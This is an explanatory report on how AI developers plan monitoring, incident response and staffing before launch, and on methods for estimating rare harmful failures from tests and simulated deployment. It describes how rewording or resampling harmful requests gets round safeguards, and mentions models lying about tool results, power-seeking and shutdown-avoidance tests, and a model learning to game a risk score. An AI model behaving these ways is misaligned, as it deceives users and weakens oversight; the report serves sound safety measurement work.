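# How AI developers plan monitoring and incident response before a system has real users

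## What is unknown when a system launches, and what must be planned anyway?

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants test them before release and monitor them afterward. They have to write three plans before release, when they have no record of how people use the new system. The monitoring plan covers what the developer's staff and software will look for, the response plan what they will do when they find a problem, and the capacity plan how many people and how much computing power will be available.

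Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether by the public, by customers or by the developer's own staff. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, and it often starts before any public release. Usage data are the records of what people or programs ask a deployed system to do and what it does in reply. Production traffic is the stream of real requests that the system handles. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working operation. This definition includes both a program that scans every reply as it goes out and a researcher who reads a sample of old conversations once a month.

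An incident is an event in which a system causes harm, or comes close enough to require a response. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses a narrower definition, keeping "AI incident" for actual harm and calling a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". Some laws are much narrower still. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), California's reporting rules for frontier developers, and New York's from 2027, cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. The broader definition is better for planning, because a developer that prepared only for what those laws make it report would prepare for very few incidents.

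### An example service

Suppose a developer expects its chat service to handle 10 million conversations a day, and the model has a harmful failure that occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000. At this frequency, called the failure's base rate, there would be 100 harmful conversations a day, or about 3,000 a month. The developer does not know the rate, and may not know that the failure exists. An employee who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day would find the failure once every 100 days on average, and in that time it would have occurred about 10,000 times.

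### The unknowns

Before launch, the developer does not know who will use the system. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted to know whether users were children, doctors, office staff or people in elder care, because the answer "changes the stakes". It is hard to find out without collecting information that identifies people, which creates a privacy problem. Businesses have a similar difficulty, since employees with an approved AI tool may still take some questions to a personal account.

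The number of users is hard to predict, even for a famous product. According to figures gathered by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and roughly 850 million in December 2025. A review team sized for the start of 2025 would have faced nearly three times as many users by the end of the year, even though there were already two years of ChatGPT usage to extrapolate from.

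How people will use the system is even harder to predict. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users steered into posting abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. Most shifts in use are less obvious. A December 2025 survey (cited by Mengesha and colleagues) found that 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice the share of a year before. Around 72% of those people had used ChatGPT and only 15% a product from a healthcare provider, so general-purpose chatbots had become health tools largely by default. Developers must also decide before release which unintended uses and foreseeable misuses their plans will cover, yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios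 systematically. The paper describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the systems around it.

The rate of failure is also unknown at launch, because tests before release run in controlled settings and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. It can stay unknown for months afterwards, because someone has to judge whether an answer was right, and in live use these judgements are often late, expensive or missing.

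Attackers, unlike ordinary users, react to the defences, so the frequency of an attack in the week before a new filter goes live is a poor guide to its frequency the week after. There is also little record of what attackers do, because they "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and nobody reports the attempts that fail. The same researchers tried to work out from public sources whether AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per use, but they could not classify either.

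These unknowns weigh differently on the three plans:

| Unknown at launch | Plan that depends on it most | Effect of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Who will use the system | Response | Staff prepared for adult customers meet a child in danger |
| How much they will use it | Capacity | Alerts arrive faster than people can read them |
| What they will use it for | Monitoring | No monitor covers the use that does the harm |
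| How often it will fail | Capacity, and the thresholds in monitoring | Too few reviewers, or monitors that flag far too much or too little |
| How attackers will adapt | Monitoring and response | Monitors go on catching last month's attack |

The capacity plan is the least reliable of the three because errors in the estimated traffic and failure rate multiply. Suppose the developer of the example service expects 10 million conversations a day and a failure rate of 1 in a million, and so plans for 10 cases a day. If traffic then reaches 30 million conversations a day and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, it gets 300 cases a day, thirty times the plan. The response plan depends least on numbers. Before the first user arrives, a developer can decide who may order a rollback (the return to the previous version of a model or setting) and whom to call at night. It is therefore reasonable to expect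 the response plan to be nearly finished at launch, and the capacity plan to include only a range and a way to add people quickly.

### Three starting positions

How wide the unknowns are depends on what the developer was already running.

Planning is easiest for an update to a product with recent traffic, such as a revised chat model that replaces last month's version and keeps the same tools and interface. The users, volume and uses mostly stay the same, and the old version's failure rates are a reasonable first guess for the new one. The main unknown is what the revised model does differently.

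When a new model launches in an existing product, the users are the same at first, but they soon try things that the old model could not do, and attackers start probing again. A developer can replay earlier conversations through the new model to estimate how it will behave, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that old traffic may stop matching real use after a major product change, a new tool, a world event or a change of season. The method also does not work for behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The failure in the example service occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and since a conversation usually has several messages, its rate per message could easily be below that limit.

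When a system has no predecessor, such as a company's first agent that acts on a user's computer, the developer faces all five unknowns at once. It can use figures from similar products and limit who gets access, but it has no traffic of its own to replay.

A company can be in several of these positions at once, because the position depends on the product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's post, based its main forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The sample excluded business accounts, the programming interface, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. Forecasts from it apply best to ordinary consumer chat, so a team launching a new model for business customers could not simply reuse them, however much chat traffic the company had.

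### What NIST found missing

The fullest survey of what practitioners lack is NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and one with 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues give a total of over 250 participants, though these figures add up to 216. They also reviewed the literature, expanding an initial set of 23 papers to 87, none released after June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme.

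The result is six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies each to the example service.

| Category | NIST's question, in brief | In the example service |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are answers as accurate after an update as before? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do replies and logs keep flowing at peak hours? |
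| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do users know when to doubt an answer? |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Are people getting round the safeguards? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Does the service meet its legal duties and enforce its own terms? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | What does heavy use do to people over a year? |

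Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The harmful answer in the example looks like a functionality monitoring case if the model produces it unprompted, and a security case if users have learned to provoke it. A developer that assigns each category to a separate team needs to specify in its plan who handles a case that could belong to either.

Rao and colleagues distinguish between gaps (areas that have had too little attention), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions. Several of these affect the plans a developer makes before launch. Monitoring practitioners lacked agreed ways to set a performance baseline and to decide how large a departure from it should trigger a review. They also knew little about who their users were and had no settled view of how often to monitor. One attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Human reviewers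 struggle to keep up when a rollout adds users quickly, thorough monitoring is expensive, and qualified staff are hard to find.

The organisers did not record the workshops, and the quotations come from notes. The findings show what a self-selected group of practitioners said they were missing in the spring of 2025. They do not measure how common each problem was, and some developers may have had methods they did not share. The report offers no solutions because its stated aim is to document the problems. The EU's AI Act and its code of practice include duties to monitor after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse the data.

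### Why the counting has to start on the first day

Exposure data, the record of how many times the system was used for each reported failure, is one item on the monitoring plan that cannot wait until the developer knows more. The number of reports a developer receives equals the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate per use and the share of failures that users report. In the example service, if users report one harmful conversation in twenty, the developer hears of 5 a day. Suppose that a month later it hears of 15. Traffic may have tripled, the failure rate may have tripled (perhaps after a change to the model), or a newspaper story may have made users three times as likely to report a failure. The first explanation calls for more reviewers and the second perhaps for a rollback, while the third may mean that the model is no worse than before. Without a count of conversations, the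 developer cannot rule out an increase in traffic.

Public tallies of AI incidents already have this defect. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares companies' risk disclosures with incident databases, notes that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. The databases rely on media coverage, and the count does not include how much people use each company's products, so it may reflect ChatGPT's popularity as much as its safety.

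Self-driving cars show how a record of use helps in interpreting incident counts. US regulators collect crash reports, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain that these reports alone don't give a crash rate, because a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash. An analysis of the operator Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because the company had logged 7.14 million miles without a human driver. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, had official mileage from California for their study of self-driving incidents. They had no such record for deepfakes, so they estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular software projects, giving older bookmarks less weight, although bookmarks are a very poor measure of how many fake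 videos people made.

Researchers can sometimes estimate exposure afterwards, but the best worked example shows how much information is lost. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support about them. They combined ChatGPT's user counts, estimates of each chatbot's share of web traffic, and OpenAI's October 2025 figure that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half. But they applied the 0.15% to both years and to every company's chatbot, so the estimated growth in exposure reflects only growth in users. The method could not have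 detected a change in how likely people were to raise the subject. Once the researchers allowed for rough errors in their inputs, their model gave only 58.6% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell.

A developer could have counted those conversations directly, but only while it still had them. Billing records may preserve the total number of requests, but they will not show how many conversations touched on self-harm under the model version that ran in March. Reports also arrive late. The average delay in Abraham and colleagues' self-driving data was 170 days, and with a delay that long the analyst needs a denominator from nearly six months earlier. Outsiders cannot supply the missing data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that existing incident reports lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, all of which developers can collect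 on their own systems.

At a minimum, the example service needs a daily count of conversations, broken down by model version, enabled tools and broad topic, and a record of which monitors were running and their settings. Privacy rules may require the developer to delete the conversations after some weeks. The developer can usually keep the aggregate counts, which are less sensitive, if it chose the topics and started counting before the deletions began.

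## What can tests say about failures that are too rare to appear in them?

Before launch, a developer has test results but no user traffic. It usually runs thousands of tests, while the harmful failure in the example service occurs in 1 conversation in 100,000, so every test will most likely pass. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that, at the present scale of use, behaviour that never appeared during development is likely to become prominent after release. A clean result still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and several newer methods try to estimate rates below that limit.

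### The rule of three

Let p be the failure rate per conversation and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If n tests produce no failures, the statistical rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate upper bound on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher than that, n tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

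If the developer of the example service runs 10,000 tests and all of them pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number in the example is 100 a day, or 1 in 100,000 conversations. A run of 10,000 tests would miss a failure that rare about 90% of the time, since 0.99999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.90.

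| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures a day this still allows | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 300 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5% |

After 10,000 clean tests, the capacity plan should allow for anything from 0 to 3,000 cases a day. Narrowing this range by testing alone would take a very large number of tests. Even a million would produce only about 10 failures, and the count could easily be 4 or 17 by chance.

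The same arithmetic applies to frontier models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate under those test conditions could still be as high as about 1 in 930. They also show how hard it is to tell whether a fix has worked. They trained a small open model further to write a safer version of one line of security code, then ran the old and new models 2,000 times each. Usually neither model failed, so the runs could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that the new model failed less often.

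### When the tests do not resemble use

The bound of 3/n holds only if the tests are independent draws from the conversations users will have. Suppose the failure in the example service occurs only when people ask about medication in a language other than English. Such conversations make up 1 in 2,000 of the total, and the model fails in 1 in 50 of them, which gives the overall rate of 1 in 100,000. An English-only test set would never find the failure, and as the set grew, the calculated bound would eventually fall below the true rate.

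A developer that suspected the failure was concentrated in medication questions in other languages would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 150 tests of such questions. Reaching the same chance with randomly drawn conversations would take 300,000 tests. Targeted tests are a better use of a limited number of tests when the developer has some idea where the failures are. But they don't give an overall failure rate on their own, because the developer must also know how common that kind of conversation is, and before launch it may only be able to guess.

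Tests are often not fully independent. A set of 10,000 tests may consist of 100 replies to each of 100 prompts. If the failure depends mainly on the prompt, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%.

Testing many prompts once each can also miss failures, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it replied once to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the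 share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Small changes of wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and not trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was 1 in a million with the original wording and about 1 in 5 with the riskiest rewording. A developer that tested only the original would have badly underestimated the risk from people asking the same thing in their own words.

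### Learning more from each test

The rule of three counts every passed test equally, even if the model came much closer to failing some than others. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. Someone with access to these probabilities can see how likely a bad answer was even when the model gave a good one.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early study of a deliberately narrow version of this problem. It estimates how often a model would choose one particular token as its next output, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same question at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and describes the weaknesses of the earlier estimators.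 Some search for inputs that trigger the token, then adjust the estimate to account for the search. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds nothing and the estimate is zero. Another estimator splits the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. This avoids zeros, but it treats the two parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate.

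Parulekar and Liu found that the best estimator depended on whether overestimates or underestimates were worse. Their method had less bias, but when they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method that overestimates could do better. A developer planning for a severe failure should usually prefer an estimate that is too high, since having spare reviewers does less harm than missing an emergency. For a minor failure, it may prefer one that is too low. However, these experiments used small models and single tokens, which is very different from estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

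### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues moved from single tokens to broader behaviours in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to use hundreds of test queries to predict what would happen with tens of thousands.

One way to estimate rare failures starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one randomly sampled reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 3 of 1,000 attempts at the same query, the elicitation probability is about 0.003. The highest values matter most because the risk is often concentrated in a few queries. If 999 of 1,000 queries have a probability of 1 in a billion and one has a probability of 1 in 100, that one query accounts for nearly all the expected failures. The highest value also tends to rise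 with use, because a larger set of queries is more likely to include a worse one.

The forecast works as follows:

1. Collect m test queries of one kind, such as attempts to get instructions for making a certain poison, drawn in the same way as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
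4. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate for each the share S of all queries that would score higher. For the tenth-highest score among 1,000 queries, this is about 1%.
5. Fit a straight line through the ten points, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
6. For a larger number of queries n, find the score that only one query in n would exceed. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
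7. Convert this score back into a probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line in step 5 approximately straight at high scores.

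Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4, and under the formula each further tenfold increase does the same. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer whose 1,000 test queries produced no bad answer could therefore foresee that some user would find a query that produces one fairly often.

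### How accurate were the forecasts?

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write up to 100,000 queries about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Sampling thousands of replies to every query would have taken too much compute, so the researchers mostly used the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it.

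The researchers forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the queries' elicitation probabilities. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, so that ordinary queries influenced the forecast, not just the riskiest ones. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

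| Quantity | Test queries | Error using the ten highest scores | Error of the log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority with far larger errors must have pulled up the average. Many of the true probabilities were also extremely small, and confusing 10⁻³⁰ with 10⁻²⁵ would not change any plan. When the researchers forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, they were within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. The new method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecast, which is an important advantage when preparing for harm.

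Two smaller experiments were closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, and looked for a key word anywhere in the reply. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the key word more than half the time. In the other experiment, the researchers varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecast. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

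The larger query sets in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this because finding the true answer at that scale would cost too much. If 1 in 10,000 of the example service's conversations is an attempt to get poison instructions, the service receives 1,000 attempts a day and 365,000 a year. A test set of 1,000 such queries could then support a forecast for the whole first year without going beyond the tested range. If the attempts are 100 times as common, the same test set is enough for only about ten days. The forecast therefore depends on a guess about usage as well as on the model.

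Forecasts of this kind are most useful for failures so serious that one case would be an emergency. Aggregate risk helps little in deciding how many reviewers to hire for the example failure, because at 100 cases a day at least one is practically certain. The capacity plan should instead be based on the expected number of cases, which is the number of queries multiplied by their average elicitation probability.

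### Why the extrapolation can come out too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the sources of error in this forecast. Some error is due to chance, because the ten highest scores vary between test sets. With the usual settings, this tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Error also arises when the true relationship is a curve, and the direction of the bend determines whether the forecast is too high or too low.

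The most dangerous error occurs when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test set happens to lack. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast is too low, possibly by a lot. In the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 60% chance of containing none of the medication questions, and fitting the line more carefully would not reveal that they were missing.

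Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. This extrapolation was less than tenfold, well within the range where Jones and colleagues had reported good results with model-written queries. Real prompts are probably more varied than generated ones, and this evidence should make planners doubt any forecast based on generated queries alone.

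The two researchers propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries into a small group and a large group, use the small group to forecast the highest risks in the large one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Without constraints, the training could improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one such run, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. So the researchers blocked changes that would directly raise a query's risk score, and the worst-case risk then fell as well. A gentler version of the training improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts, by a factor of 3.2 overall.

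This work covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly measures the first token of a reply. Training against a risk score can teach a model to score well without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model in none. The method is promising, but a developer launching a frontier model today would have little evidence that it works at that size.

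### Making rare replies common enough to count

Jones and colleagues had to rely on fixed sentences and key words because measuring a small elicitation probability properly takes very many replies. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed with importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They sampled from a modified model that misbehaves often and corrected for the modification.

The correction weights each harmful reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the modified one. Suppose the modified model gives 100 harmful replies in 500 attempts, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the real model. Each reply then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 attempts, an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 direct samples from the real model, the developer would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

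Angell and colleagues build the modified model by finding the difference between the original's internal activations on harmful and harmless replies, then adding that difference to its activations as it writes. They tune the strength of the change on a tenth of the queries, because a model pushed too far produces harmful replies that the original would hardly ever write. On tests of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded queries also predicted the worst-case risk in the remaining 70% well. This provides the measurement that Jones and colleagues lacked, but the second group was only about twice as large as the first, so it did not test extrapolation to a much larger set of queries.

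Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, pair a safe model with a less safe version of it, which a developer often has from an earlier stage of training. They blend the two models' scores for each next token in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line as the safe model's share rose. For example, if a blend with 70% of the safe model complies 10% of the time, one with 80% complies 1% of the time and one with 90% complies 0.1% of the time, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.01% for the safe model alone.

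On the open model Qwen 3 4B, this approach needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling. The comparison measured how well each method separated requests the model would eventually answer from those it refused in all of 100,000 attempts. A method can separate requests well and still get the rates wrong, so this result does not show how accurately the approach would forecast daily failures. Pernice and Aranguri also note that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings.

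Reichherzer and colleagues tested a method for estimating failure rates. It reverses the changes that safety training made to a model's token probabilities, and continues past the original model until failures are frequent. It then uses a single batch of 1,024 graded replies to calculate the modified model's failure rate and how quickly that rate falls on the way back to the safe model. In 37 of 41 cases, the resulting estimate for the safe model was within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates down to a few in 100,000. For comparison, they applied importance sampling to the same batch. It worked well when a failure could take only one form, but its estimates could be far off for longer programs. In one task, none of the failing programs that the safe model wrote appeared among the modified model's failures, and importance sampling gave about one-eightieth of the true rate.

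An error of a factor of three would be acceptable for a capacity plan, since an estimate of 100 cases a day would mean between about 33 and 300. But the tests covered only one model with 8 billion parameters, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. These methods also measure how often a model fails on a given prompt, so to get a rate for the whole service, a developer would have to repeat the measurement over a realistic set of prompts, which a new product does not have.

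A company that buys access to someone else's model usually cannot modify it or see all its token probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a method that needs only prompts and replies. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst replies, searches near them for prompts with even worse replies, and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the worst tenth, the final group represents about 1 in 10,000 of the original prompts. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long replies. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use, because the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule and do not resemble what people type. A buyer could use the results to compare two models, but not to decide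 how many reviewers to hire.

### Attackers

A failure rate measured on random queries can be far too low for attackers, who choose their queries deliberately. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt to the model's answers, but real attackers can repeat or reword a query that fails. If a query works 1 time in 1,000, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, which is the rule of three in reverse. For the xenophobia request, only 25 rewordings, none meant as attacks, produced the rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 5.

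Once someone finds a prompt that produces harmful output, others can copy it. If 1 conversation in 1,000 on the example service used a shared prompt that succeeded 1 time in 5, there would be 2,000 harmful conversations a day instead of 100. The plan should therefore treat estimates of rare failures as figures for ordinary use. For attacks, it makes more sense to assume that someone will find a working prompt and to prepare for its spread.

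### Errors in grading

All these estimates depend on a grader, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. Developers often use another language model as the grader because people are too slow. Angell and colleagues list the grading model's mistakes among the limitations of their method. When failures are very rare, even an accurate grader can make more mistakes than there are failures to find.

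Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000 and catches 9 out of 10 real failures. A million test conversations with the example model contain about 10 real failures. The grader catches 9 of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless replies, so the measured failure rate is around 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. People can correct this by reading everything the grader flagged, which would take one person about a week at two minutes per reply.

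Failures that the grader misses are harder to correct for because nobody reads the replies that passed. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, the upper bound after n clean tests becomes 3/(n × s). For a subtle failure that the grader catches 1 time in 10, the upper bound from the 10,000 clean tests rises from 3,000 failures a day to 30,000. A developer can estimate s by giving the grader replies that people have already identified as failures. The modified models described above could supply many of these replies, although the grader may do worse on forms of failure that those models seldom produce.

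Reichherzer and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures that a program could check, such as whether code was secure. A program can't check in the same way whether advice is harmful, so an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 for bad medical answers is only as reliable as the grader's medical judgement.

### Failures that nobody has defined

Each of these methods starts with a description of the failure, and the estimate covers only failures that fit it. A chatbot that gradually encouraged lonely users to rely on it and withdraw from their friends could pass every test for dangerous instructions, and each reply might look kind. Tests limited to single conversations would miss the pattern even if the developer had thought of it.

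Before launch, a developer can have people read a random sample of test conversations without a checklist and note anything that seems wrong. This is slow, and the rule of three also applies to it. If the readers find nothing troubling in 1,000 conversations, there could still be 30,000 troubling ones a day after launch, even if the readers would recognise any troubling conversation they read.

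## Can conversations with an earlier model predict how a new one will behave?

To estimate how often a model will fail across a whole service, a developer needs a realistic set of prompts. A developer updating an existing product can take them from its own logs. In deployment simulation, the developer gives an unreleased model the openings of earlier conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to forecast the behaviour of three models in the GPT-5 series, then compared the forecasts with what the models did in real use.

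### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample openings. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. Regenerate the reply. The new model answers the message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Audit for new failures. An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer is not yet tracking.
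4. Freeze the graders and forecast. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the grading model and counts how often each kind occurs. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast.
5. Measure again after release. The developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Because the sampling is random, nobody has to guess where the failures are. In the earlier example, a model fails on 1 in 50 medication questions in languages other than English. If each conversation were a single question and reply, a sample of 200,000 openings would include about 100 such questions, and the new model would fail on about two. The audit might reveal the problem from two cases, but they are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

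The graders must stay the same between steps 4 and 5. A stricter grader would find more failures after release even if the model behaved exactly as forecast.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it does not include the user's reaction to the new model. It misses a failure that builds up over many turns unless the failure is already visible in that reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

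### The data and the comparisons

Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All took place between August 2025 and March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason in writing before they reply. The researchers left out business, API and coding traffic, temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, and all users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who want to hide misuse may be more likely to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission. The check after release used the same filtered traffic, so it could not show whether the forecasts held for the people left out.

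The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply of each conversation, and for the second group it also read the model's written reasoning.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. The first was a set of tests that OpenAI already used in launch decisions, which gave new models difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests covered nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, which requires no testing of the new model and covers every category.

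### Predicting whether a failure will become more common

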